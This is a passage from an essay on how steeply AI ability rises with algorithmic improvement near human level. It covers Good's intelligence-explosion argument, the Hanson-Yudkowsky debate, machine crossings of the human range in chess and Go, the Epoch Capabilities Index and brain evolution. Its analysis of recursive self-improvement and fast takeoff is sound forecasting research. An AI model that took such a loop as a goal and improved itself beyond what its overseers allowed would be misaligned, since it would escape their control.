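# Returns to Algorithmic Improvement in General Intelligence Near Human Level

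## The question and the terms it needs

Returns to algorithmic improvement are the gains in ability that an artificial intelligence (AI) system gets from better methods of training and running it, rather than from more hardware. How large those gains are around human level is an important open question. Suppose an AI system does most intellectual work about as well as a competent professional, and its developers find a somewhat better training method. The new version might be a little more able than the old one, or it might surpass every human. Since a system at that level can do AI research, a further question is whether the added ability is enough to find the next improvement, and how long that would take.

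The idea of a runaway loop goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who gave its classic statement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). For decades nobody could measure any part of the loop. AI systems now do some of the work in the laboratories that build them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 announcement by OpenAI that the share of the company's research computing used to run AI for in-house coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

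### Four links

Research effort means the people working on AI methods, any AI systems working alongside them, and the computing power ("compute") their experiments use. This effort raises algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Efficiency doubles when the same result takes half the compute. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model that matches the text prediction of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is a doubling in training efficiency about every nine months. Efficiency in running a finished model is a separate quantity, and improving it allows more copies of the same AI, or faster ones, to run on the same compute.

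Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Increasing effective compute in training produces a more capable AI, which adds to the research effort that improves algorithmic efficiency, creating a feedback loop.

Suppose a lab with a fixed stock of chips spends twelve months doubling its training efficiency. Its next model gets twice the effective compute from the same hardware. That model solves 60 per cent of a set of research problems, up from its predecessor's 50 per cent, and using it raises the lab's research effort by 30 per cent. Assume that research speeds up in proportion to effort. If the next doubling takes as much work as the last, it arrives after about nine months. But researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. If the next doubling takes 50 per cent more work, the lab needs about fourteen months, so progress slows down even though AI is now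 doing part of the research. If the new model had instead raised research effort by 60 per cent, this harder doubling would have taken about eleven months, and progress would have sped up.

| Link | What its slope measures | In the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort to algorithmic efficiency | How many doublings a given amount of research buys | One doubling for twelve months' work, the next for eighteen months' worth |
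| Efficiency and hardware to effective compute | Fixed by definition: one multiplies the other | Twice the efficiency, twice the effective compute |
| Effective compute to ability | How much more able a doubling makes the AI | From 50 to 60 per cent of the problems |
| Ability to research effort | How much research the added ability is worth | 30 per cent more |

"Returns" can mean the slope of any of these links, which causes a lot of confusion. Someone who says that returns are steep may mean that one doubling of effective compute turns an average researcher into the best in the world. Someone else may mean that a lab with twice the research effort gets four times the efficiency. Both claims could be true, but neither implies the other, because a lab might get a dramatically better AI from every doubling of effective compute and still need ten years to achieve each doubling.

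The philosopher Toby Ord makes a related complaint about many recent economic models in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In these models, the AI does research about as well as a human and then improves only in efficiency, meaning it produces more output per unit of compute on tasks it can already do. It does not gain capability, meaning the power to do tasks it could not do before. Ord calls the result a labour explosion and treats it as a lower bound, since the AI could also work on becoming smarter.

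Cunningham and colleagues put the slopes on a common footing by writing each as an elasticity: the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one per cent change in another, other things held fixed. For an output $Y$ and an input $X$,

$$\varepsilon_{Y,X} = \frac{\partial \log Y}{\partial \log X}.$$

With a constant elasticity of 0.5, doubling the input raises the output by 41 per cent; with an elasticity of 2, it quadruples the output. Elasticities multiply along a chain, so the strength of the whole loop is

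$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A},$$

where $r$ is the returns to software research (the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles), $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the response of research effort to ability, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the response of ability to algorithmic efficiency. There are three factors for four links because the step to effective compute is one for one.

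That last convenience depends on a better algorithm saving the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, which may not be true. In a 2025 study that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that training algorithms have improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of the largest models. In the extreme case, a better algorithm gives a lab no benefit until the lab has bought enough chips for large training runs.

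### Ability has no natural unit

Compute can be measured in operations and research effort in hours or dollars, but ability is harder to measure. Ord notes the familiar problem that nobody agrees on what intelligence is, and adds that even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems from least to most intelligent, the ranking would not measure how far apart they are.

Chess shows how much the size of an improvement depends on the scale used to measure it. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a strength score, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) compares Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, with Deep Rybka 3, a later program running on an ordinary desktop processor. Deep Blue was rated around 2,700, and Deep Rybka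 3 was rated 3,202 with about a fifth of the arithmetic speed. The hardware comparison is rough, since Deep Blue also had special-purpose chess chips, but better algorithms clearly account for much of the improvement. The rating rose by 19 per cent, but that percentage means little because the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary. The odds improved by a factor of 18. In a match between the two, Deep Rybka 3 would take about 95 per cent of the points, compared with 50 per cent against an equal opponent.

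The same thing happens with reliability. If an AI improves from one mistake in every hundred steps to one in every thousand, its share of correct steps rises by less than one percentage point, but the average stretch of work between mistakes becomes ten times longer. Economic value is another measure. Good cites an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world, a lead over other economists that an economics exam presumably would not have shown.

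A widely used yardstick for AI models in general is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues take a slope from Epoch's data that amounts to about 4.5 index points per doubling of training compute. If ability is the index itself, returns diminish, because each further 4.5 points requires twice as much compute as the last. Cunningham and colleagues instead define ability as the exponential of the index. With the same data, this definition gives an elasticity of about 6.5, so each doubling of compute multiplies ability by roughly 90.

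The choice of ability scale cancels out over the full feedback loop. If the scale is stretched, each doubling of compute yields more units of ability, but each unit adds proportionately less research, so the product stays the same. We can therefore ask whether AI progress is self-reinforcing without choosing a scale, but a claim that ability rises steeply near human level is incomplete without one.

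One way to measure returns is to count the doublings of effective compute a machine needs to cross the human range on a task, which is the span of ability between a weak human performer and the best one. This number depends on the task and on who counts as a weak performer, but not on how the ability scale is stretched.

Another measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, developed it. Time is at least a real unit, but Ord warns against reading too much into the measure. METR's tasks go up to 16 hours of human work, and even an infinite time horizon would mean only perfect reliability on the kinds of computer task in the test. Such a system might still be poor, for instance, at learning from few examples or having original ideas.

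### Good's argument

Good had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, and was talking about an "explosion" by 1959, in the IBM lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. In the very short 1965 version, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

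If such a machine exists, it follows from the definition that it is better than people at designing machines. But the definition doesn't determine how much better each new machine is. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale, the successor designs one that is 5 points better again, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine in the series designs a better one, but none is ever 20 points better than the first. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection in economic terms, arguing that diminishing returns or a bottleneck somewhere in the loop may prevent an explosion.

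Good also treats machine design as purely intellectual, so his argument leaves out the chips and experiments that a designer needs. It doesn't include a time scale either, so a series of ever larger improvements arriving ten years apart would satisfy every premise.

The philosopher David Chalmers took the argument as his starting point in *The Singularity* and later named its missing premise, the proportionality thesis. As Yudkowsky quotes it, the thesis is that an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems that one can design. This would strengthen the argument considerably, but the thesis compares amounts of intelligence, so it cannot be true or false until someone chooses a scale for measuring it.

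Good did have a view on steepness, but gave it outside the famous passage. Good granted that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that one costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) contains a bolder claim. Going from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard to one with that of a human baby would multiply the expense many times, and then "a further small percentage increase in cost" would reach the baby Newton and better. Both claims concern how ability responds to spending near human level, which is very close to the question at issue, but Good offered almost no support for them. In the 1962 essay, Good conceded that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and added in a note that very large brains might be impossible to organise. Good still thought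 it more likely than not that there was no ceiling, and guessed that the machines would arrive in 1978.

### From Good to curves of return

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky first debated the argument at length in public in 2008, in blog posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson asked what it would take to believe a company that planned to improve its tools, use them to build better tools, and emerge able to dominate most industries. Douglas Engelbart's team had come close to trying this in the 1960s, when it set out to build computer tools that would help it build more of them. The team produced the mouse and a working hypertext system, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community, and that a few brilliant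 insights don't get a team very far.

Yudkowsky thought that such cases missed what was new about AI. Science and computers had changed a great deal, but the human brain behind them had not. He therefore wanted to plot "optimization power in" against "optimized product out", roughly the strength of the problem-solver against the quality of its solutions, rather than progress against time. When the product is a better problem-solver, the output feeds back into the input. A comment under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, one of the 2008 posts, puts this into algebra by taking a curve of progress over time, $y = F(t)$, and rewriting it as $dy/dt = F(y)$, so that the pace depends on the level already reached. The commenter concedes that most AIs would not take off this way, because a flat curve stays flat when fed back into itself. A reply calls it an open question which kinds of AI would.

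Hanson's other objection was that a system with full power to rewrite itself need not have the wisdom to do so usefully. Here he doubted whether ability turns into research, whereas the Engelbart story is about how much research an improvement takes. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011), his summary of a later live debate, he added a claim about the size of single discoveries, that one team was quite unlikely to find an architectural innovation that took it from tiny to ruling the world in a few weeks.

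In 2013 Yudkowsky tried to turn the debate into a research programme. In Yudkowsky's view, the key unknown was the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", and each side should draw its return-on-investment curve and say which historical observations would refute it. Yudkowsky drew an analogy with the multiplication factor $k$ in nuclear physics, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if $k$ is below one and grows if it is above one. The corresponding outcomes for AI were an intelligence "fizzle", a "combustion" at about the pace of economic growth, and an "explosion". Yudkowsky argued for the explosion, partly on the evidence of human evolution.

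The nuclear case also shows that the strength of feedback does not alone determine its speed. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, $k$ was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes, because the reaction depended on a small fraction of neutrons that arrive late. With the same $k$ and no late neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, the corresponding question is how long takeoff lasts, where takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a slow one lasts years or more.

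The argument for a fizzle, as Yudkowsky describes it, is that most search problems are exponentially large, so a quantity of work $w$ improves performance only by $\log(w)$. Adding that improvement back in as extra work changes almost nothing. If $w$ is 1,000, the first round yields 6.908, the second yields 6.915, and the third matches the second to three decimal places. The arithmetic is correct, but it adds performance to work as if they had the same unit. Each doubling of computing power gives a chess program a steady gain in Elo points, which looks logarithmic, but each gain multiplies the program's odds of winning. The fizzle follows only if ability also contributes to research on the logarithmic scale.

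Yudkowsky left the curves as an open problem. Thirteen years later, Cunningham and colleagues can roughly estimate the returns to research and how ability responds to efficiency. They report "almost no evidence" on the remaining factor, which is how much research effort grows when the AI becomes more able.

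## How wide the range of human ability is for a machine

If the human range is narrow, an AI that reaches the bottom of it will soon pass the top, even if each improvement is modest. The best-known argument that it is narrow comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. Yudkowsky draws intelligence as a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein all towards the left end and a lot of empty space to the right, whereas most people picture a line that runs only from the village idiot to Einstein. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used much the same picture in *Superintelligence* (2014).

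### The village idiot and Einstein

The argument has four premises:

1. A dull person and a genius have nearly the same brain design. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and whatever genetic differences separate them are minor adjustments.
2. The difference in design between any human and a chimpanzee is far larger.
3. Einstein is nowhere near the limit of what a mind could do.
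4. AI development moves along this scale of designs without slowing down at human level.

If the range of human ability is narrow and AI improves at a steady pace, an AI would spend a long time below the village idiot and very little time between the village idiot and Einstein. Yudkowsky argues that there is plenty of room above Einstein because human brains evolved for hunting and arguing over the meat, and are poorly suited to physics. Even multiplying two three-digit numbers without paper takes a person's full concentration. He offers no comparable defence of the steady pace, on which the conclusion about speed depends.

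The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky attributed this to a cultural gap, since people who grow up on science fiction are used to imagining minds the size of planets. But Hofstadter may have been thinking of a different quantity. Yudkowsky's line shows differences in brain design. On a line showing achievement in physics, Einstein would be very far from the village idiot, who would be about level with the chimpanzee.

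Both of them could be right. If a tiny difference in design produces an enormous difference in achievement, then returns to improving the design are steep near human level. Hofstadter's objection can therefore serve as a premise in the argument for an explosive crossing of the human range, even though it sounds like a reason to expect a slow one. Neither argument shows how much research it would take to find the small change.

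How much human performance varies depends heavily on what one measures. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, gives the example of the footballer Zinedine Zidane. He did not run ten times faster than an ordinary professional or kick the ball ten times harder, but the best players can exceed the rest by orders of magnitude in championships or lifetime earnings. This may be partly because the winner of a match takes nearly all the rewards, however small the margin.

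The time people need for a task also varies widely. The same essay mentions that METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than outside testers at tasks from METR's codebase, although some of that lead presumably came from knowing the code. On the hardest tasks a ratio stops making sense, because an average physicist of 1915 might never have discovered general relativity, however long they worked.

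### How long the crossings took

Games give a cleaner record because people and programs play by the same rules. The research group AI Impacts (2020) collected the dates when machines passed through the human range on several tasks.

| Task | Bottom of the range | Top of the range | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Champion, 1994 | About 38 |
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Champion, 2006 | About 49 |
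| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Champion, 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 20 |
| Image recognition | Untrained person, about 2012 | Trained person, about 2015 | 3 |

Some of these dates are uncertain. For draughts, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) infers beginner level from a 1956 television demonstration of Arthur Samuel's program. The end date comes from a match in which the program Chinook drew six games with Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew through illness. Chinook never beat Tinsley, who was far better than any other human player, so one exceptional person sets the top of the range. For Go, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about the early programs, which didn't play in human tournaments. The end date for Go is more certain because AlphaGo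 beat the world's top-ranked player in May 2017, and a version released that October won 89 games out of 100 against the May version.

Chess is the most useful case because it has a rating scale. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives Elo ratings of about 800 for a beginner, 1,500 for an average player and 2,200 for a professional. The first complete chess program, in 1957, seems to have played at about 800. The study dates the end of the crossing to 2006, not to Deep Blue's victory in 1997, because winning one match does not prove a higher rating. In 2006 Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2,902, and Kasparov, the top human, had 2,851. By July 2020 the best program had reached 3,558. Machines had therefore gained about 2,750 points since beginner level, and roughly three quarters of that gain was within the human range, so the range is wide on this scale.

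A defender of Yudkowsky's picture could reasonably reply that his claim concerns innate design, while the gap between a chess beginner and a champion comes mostly from learning. The beginner is usually an ordinary person who hasn't practised, and the champion has trained for years. This reply protects the claim but makes it less useful for predicting AI. If most of the difference between weak and strong performers comes from learning, an AI has to do that learning too, and the similarity of the two players' brains is little help in estimating how much training that takes.

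Machines crossed the human range much faster in image recognition than in chess. The image-recognition test allows five guesses at what a picture shows. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), machines took more than 14 years to match an untrained person and then only three to match a trained one. The range is also narrower by definition, because it starts with an adult who has been recognising objects since infancy. The chess crossing would have looked shorter too if that study had started with an equally experienced player.

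Models have also advanced quickly in mathematics. GSM8K, a set of school word problems for testing language models, came out in 2021. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). That October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a central problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In about five years, models went from school exercises to problems that had defeated specialists for decades. That is much faster than in chess, even though the range from a schoolchild to a leading mathematician is wide by ordinary standards.

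Language models are hard to place on a scale of human ability that starts at the village idiot, because their strengths and weaknesses differ so much from a person's. A model can beat most graduates at one task and fail another that a child finds easy. There was no single date on which a language model reached the ability of a dull person, so there is no starting point for timing progress through the rest of the human range.

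### Years and doublings

The time a crossing takes depends on two things:

$$\text{years} = \frac{\text{doublings of effective compute needed}}{\text{doublings per year}}.$$

The number of doublings of effective compute describes the returns, while the number of doublings per year also depends on how much people spend. According to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the compute used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and the efficiency of the main stage of language-model training has grown about threefold a year. Together, these multiply effective compute by 12 to 15 each year, or nearly four doublings. The fast crossings in image recognition and mathematics happened during this boom.

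An AI that improves its own software on a fixed stock of chips would benefit only from the threefold yearly growth in efficiency, or about 1.6 doublings a year. Crossing the human range, if it took five years with growing hardware budgets, would take nearly twelve on the same chips, unless the AI also sped up the research.

Chess allows a rough count of how many times processor speed doubled as programs rose to the level of the best humans. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* tracks the strongest program in each year's rating list, running on ordinary hardware of the time. In 1984, the top program was rated 1,631 on a 4 MHz processor. In 2005, Shredder 9 passed the best humans on a 1,200 MHz processor. If Kasparov's 2,851 marks the best human level, programs gained about 1,220 points while clock speed increased 300-fold, or about 150 points for each of 8.2 doublings.

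Some of the gain came from better software. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares versions of the program Stockfish and attributes 30 to 50 per cent of recent progress in computer chess to hardware and the rest to algorithms. If the split was similar between 1984 and 2005, one doubling of processor speed was worth about 45 to 75 points on its own. Kasparov's rating was 1,351 points above an average player's 1,500. To close that gap with unchanged software, a program would have needed 18 to 30 doublings, or between 260,000 and a billion times the computing power.

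Even this estimate is probably too low, because a 2005 processor did more work in each clock cycle than a 1984 one. The human range in chess is clearly wide when measured in compute. Kasparov's odds of beating the average player would be about 2,400 to one, so in this example the odds grow roughly as the square root of computing power, improving about tenfold with a hundred times the compute.

The same 18 to 30 doublings could take very different lengths of time. Clock speeds in the chess data doubled about every two and a half years, and at that rate crossing the human range would take between 46 and 78 years on hardware alone. At the recent growth rate of effective compute in AI, it would take five to eight years. The crossing would be almost ten times faster, even though the range is just as wide and each doubling improves performance just as much. A forecaster who saw only the dates might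 wrongly conclude that returns had become ten times steeper.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The chess estimate is an average over two decades, so it can't show whether a doubling adds more ability at some levels than at others. If ability rises faster near human level, each doubling should add more as models approach that level. Checking this for AI models in general requires a scale that works for both weak and strong models. Individual tests don't provide one, because early models score nearly zero on hard tests and later models get almost everything right on easy ones.

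The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this by linking many tests together. The method comes from educational testing, where, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, it allows examiners to compare students who sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the version behind the index. They assume that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

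$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. If $\alpha_b$ is 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores 88 per cent and a model one unit below it scores 27 per cent. A computer then searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

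The published index rescales the same scores to make them easier to read. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, reports that the index is fixed at 130 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5. On the original scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

No information about compute goes into the fit, so any relation between capability and compute is a finding and not an assumption. Ho and colleagues find that capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute $F_m$:

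$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b.$$

The slope $k$ is the return to compute, and $b$ rises as algorithms improve. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family contains models of several sizes trained the same way, so differences within a family should come from compute. The average slope was 0.168. At that slope, going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 without better algorithms would have taken nine doublings of training compute, about a 500-fold increase. This estimate is very rough because the three families' slopes range from 0.12 to 0.20, so the increase could be anywhere from 190-fold to 6,300-fold.

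Across all models with known training compute, the slope is 0.22. Ho and colleagues expect this figure to be too high, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, and a simple comparison counts all of the improvement as the effect of compute. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of about 4.5 index points per doubling also comes from comparing models, so it probably has the same bias. Reducing it in proportion would give about 3.4 points.

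Cunningham and colleagues treat the line as straight over many orders of magnitude of compute, and their best guess is that the slope hardly changes as models improve. Taken at face value, this is evidence against an upward bend. The newest of the three Llama families has the lowest slope, which would suggest a downward bend, but Ho and colleagues could not explain that result and are suspicious of it.

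### What the straight line could hide

The index covers AI models and benchmarks but not people, so it can show that one model is 20 points above another, but not where the human range begins or ends, or how many doublings it spans. The evidence on compute is also thinnest for the models that matter most, because leading companies rarely disclose how much they use. In a discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index's developers acknowledge that compute data are much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones. The slope within families comes from twelve Llama models, all well behind today's best, so it could not reveal a change in returns that happens only near the level of a good AI researcher.

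The spacing of the scale is also a problem. On a straight line, one more unit of capability should mean the same amount of improvement everywhere, but here the unit comes from the assumed S-shaped curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight ramp that is flat at both ends, and it fitted the scores equally well. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that if benchmarks need not all share one curve, the data show only which models are better, not by how much. The spacing also doesn't always match people's impressions. In Ho and colleagues' analysis, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 may have been twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many users felt that the earlier step was larger.

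The same models look very different when time horizon is the measure. Ho and colleagues find that the horizon in minutes is close to

$$\exp(3.69\,C_m - 4.58),$$

a formula that accounts for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. With the Llama slope, each doubling of compute multiplies the horizon by about 1.5, so a steady climb on the index corresponds to explosive growth in hours. The explosive version has odd implications of its own. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had 719. If ability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would have added more ability than all the previous history of AI.

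The y-axis essay suggests that the mismatch may arise because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task becomes harder relative to that person's ability. A steady rise in ability would then produce an exponential rise in time horizon, without any change in the underlying returns. This seems plausible to the extent that a mathematics student who solves a problem 100 times faster than a layman is not, in any ordinary sense, 100 times more able. But the relevant measure for the feedback loop is useful research, which might follow the index, the time horizon or neither.

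A real bend could also be hard to distinguish from a change in the tests. Ho and colleagues find that the leading models' progress on the index rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024, shortly before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Better algorithms may have begun to produce larger gains. But the y-axis essay notes that many new benchmarks appeared around the same time, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where the new models are strongest. It calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about one and a half times as sharply as older ones, though its author calls the case far from conclusive. The method for detecting accelerations also reported one 38 per cent of the time when Ho and colleagues ran it on simulated data with steady progress.

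A single score can also hide differences in returns between fields. Claude models do better than their overall capability predicts on a software engineering benchmark and worse on one that involves recognising places from images, where Google's Gemini models do better than predicted. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes separate scores for software engineering and mathematics alongside the general one. Suppose that a doubling of compute used to add four points in both coding and writing, and now adds six in coding and two in writing. The average gain is still four, so the general index stays on trend, but an AI company that uses its models to write research code would be getting much steeper returns.

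Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by separating "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow capabilities need to rise steeply for AI research to accelerate. They consider this uneven acceleration more likely in the near term than a general one, because it is easy to check whether an AI has made a program faster but hard to check most other work. The reverse could also happen, with models improving steeply at exam questions but slowly at judging which experiments to run.

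Finally, the line shows the response to compute, and better algorithms may help large training runs more than small ones. In Ho and colleagues' main analysis, algorithmic progress raises the intercept $b$, which lifts the whole line equally. If it raises the slope $k$ instead, each line is still straight, but better algorithms help more when a lab has more compute. Ho and colleagues had too few leading models at widely different levels of compute to test this.

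## What brains and human evolution suggest

We have little direct data on how much algorithmic improvements raise AI capability near human level. But general intelligence has reached that level once before, during human evolution, and people who expect steep returns often cite that case.

Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor some 6 million years ago, according to *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007). That is recent compared with the more than 500 million years that animals with brains have existed. A human brain is about 1,350 cubic centimetres and a chimpanzee's a little under 400, and the two have the same main parts. Yet humans have built nuclear power stations and landed on the Moon, and chimpanzees have done nothing comparable. If modest changes to a brain had such large effects, modest changes to an AI approaching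 human level might too.

Chimpanzees are only a stand-in for the common ancestor they share with humans, because they have been evolving for the same 6 million years as we have. They seem to be a reasonable stand-in. *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees* puts the split between bonobos and chimpanzees at around 2 million years ago, and neither has since developed anything like human technology.

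The human brain is three or four times as large as the chimpanzee brain, a difference of 1.6 to 2 doublings. That is far fewer than the 18 to 30 doublings that separate an average chess player from Kasparov. If size alone explained the difference between the species, less than a year of growth in training compute at the recent rate could take an AI from chimpanzee level to human level.

However, the amount of brain tissue can't be the whole explanation. In their 2011 live debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed Yudkowsky's point that four chimpanzees together have about as much brain tissue as one human and still cannot compete with one. Either having the tissue in a single brain matters a great deal, or human brains also work differently, or humans have something that isn't in the brain at birth.

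### Size or algorithms

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has made the best-known case for size. She counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform liquid and counting the cell nuclei in samples of it. By her counts, a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that does much of the brain's reasoning and planning. She estimates that a chimpanzee's cortex has about 6 billion.

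In most mammals, a brain ten times larger has only about four times as many neurons, because the neurons get bigger too. In primates, the number of neurons rises almost in proportion to brain size. An African elephant's cortex weighs about twice as much as a human's but has only a third as many neurons. A human brain has roughly as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size, so Herculano-Houzel describes it as a scaled-up primate brain. In psychology, Cantlon (2024) similarly attributes distinctively human abilities to a greater capacity for information rather than to new mental mechanisms.

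On this account, human evolution is mainly evidence about returns to compute rather than to better algorithms, because the algorithms would have stayed much the same. But a neuron count doesn't show how the neurons are connected or how they learn, just as a transistor count doesn't show what program a computer is running.

Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference was algorithmic. He argues that if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had been enough to produce a human, the process would have taken much less time, since natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly. This assumes that bigger brains did not have drawbacks large enough to hold back natural selection. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?*, a study of the social origins of human intelligence, mentions that larger heads required earlier births and changes to the female pelvis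 that had their own drawbacks. A growing brain also needs more food. These drawbacks might have slowed the evolution of bigger brains even if size was all that mattered.

The dispute is hard to settle with fossils because they preserve a brain's size but not its wiring. It is easier to accept Yudkowsky's more cautious conclusion that going from *Australopithecus* to modern humans did not take a hundredfold increase in brain size. This is evidence against the view that every step up in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware, at least when algorithms can improve too.

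### Why the brain kept growing

Yudkowsky warns against treating the growth of the brain as a direct measure of how intelligence increases with brain size. His own inference from that growth starts from the fact that a human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to the immune system or muscle. Natural selection should enlarge the brain only until a little more energy would help survival and reproduction just as much elsewhere in the body.

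Suppose a mutation improves the brain's algorithms, so that the same thinking takes less of the body's energy. The brain should then shrink if extra thinking has little value, but grow if better algorithms make each additional neuron more useful. The second case resembles what economists call the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient light bulbs can lead people to use so much more light that they spend more on lighting in total. Human ancestors' brains grew about fourfold by Yudkowsky's figure, so he concludes that the marginal return to brain size was rising, presumably because the algorithms were improving.

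The inference concerns returns in fitness, meaning success in surviving and reproducing. If $F$ is fitness, $I$ is cognitive ability and $B$ is brain size, the marginal return is

$$\frac{dF}{dB} = \frac{dF}{dI} \times \frac{dI}{dB}.$$

The term $dI/dB$ is how much ability a little more brain adds, and $dF/dI$ is how much that ability helps an animal to reproduce. A rise in either would have made the brain grow, but only $dI/dB$ has a clear counterpart in AI.

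There are good reasons to think $dF/dI$ did rise. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* describes two self-reinforcing processes that might explain the growth of the brain. In one, people compete to outwit one another, so each person's intelligence raises the value of everyone else's. In the other, groups accumulate useful knowledge, so a brain that can absorb more of it becomes more valuable. Either process could enlarge the brain even if each extra neuron added no more ability than the last. A better diet would have a similar effect by making it easier to meet the brain's energy needs. Yudkowsky accepts part of this objection, granting that a small cognitive advantage could bring a large reproductive one if people preferred the cleverest mates, and that AI research has no equivalent reward.

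The end of brain growth is also a problem for the argument. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and people with larger-than-average heads are usually born safely. Yudkowsky infers that there has been no strong selection for larger brains in very recent evolution, and allows that returns may have levelled off. If brain growth is evidence of rising returns, its end is some evidence that returns stopped rising at about the human level. Growth may also have stopped because the biological drawbacks of larger brains increased, but that would still not make the halt evidence of steep returns.

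### The pace of evolution

Yudkowsky also argues that if each improvement had been much harder than the last, brain growth should have slowed over the past few million years. The fossil record instead shows brain size growing at a steady or slightly increasing rate, and evidence from tools and campfires seems to fit the same pattern.

One objection is that selection for intelligence may have become stronger. As our ancestors did more with their brains, competition among them would have depended more on intelligence and less on traits like strength. Stronger selection could then have sustained the rate of improvement, much as a lab can sustain its rate of progress by hiring more researchers. Yudkowsky agrees that selection probably did become stronger, so he claims only that returns to selection were not strongly diminishing, rather than that they were clearly increasing.

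He supports this with a formula from population genetics. A new mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction $s$ has a probability of about $2s$ of spreading through the whole population, and takes about

$$\frac{2\ln N}{s}$$

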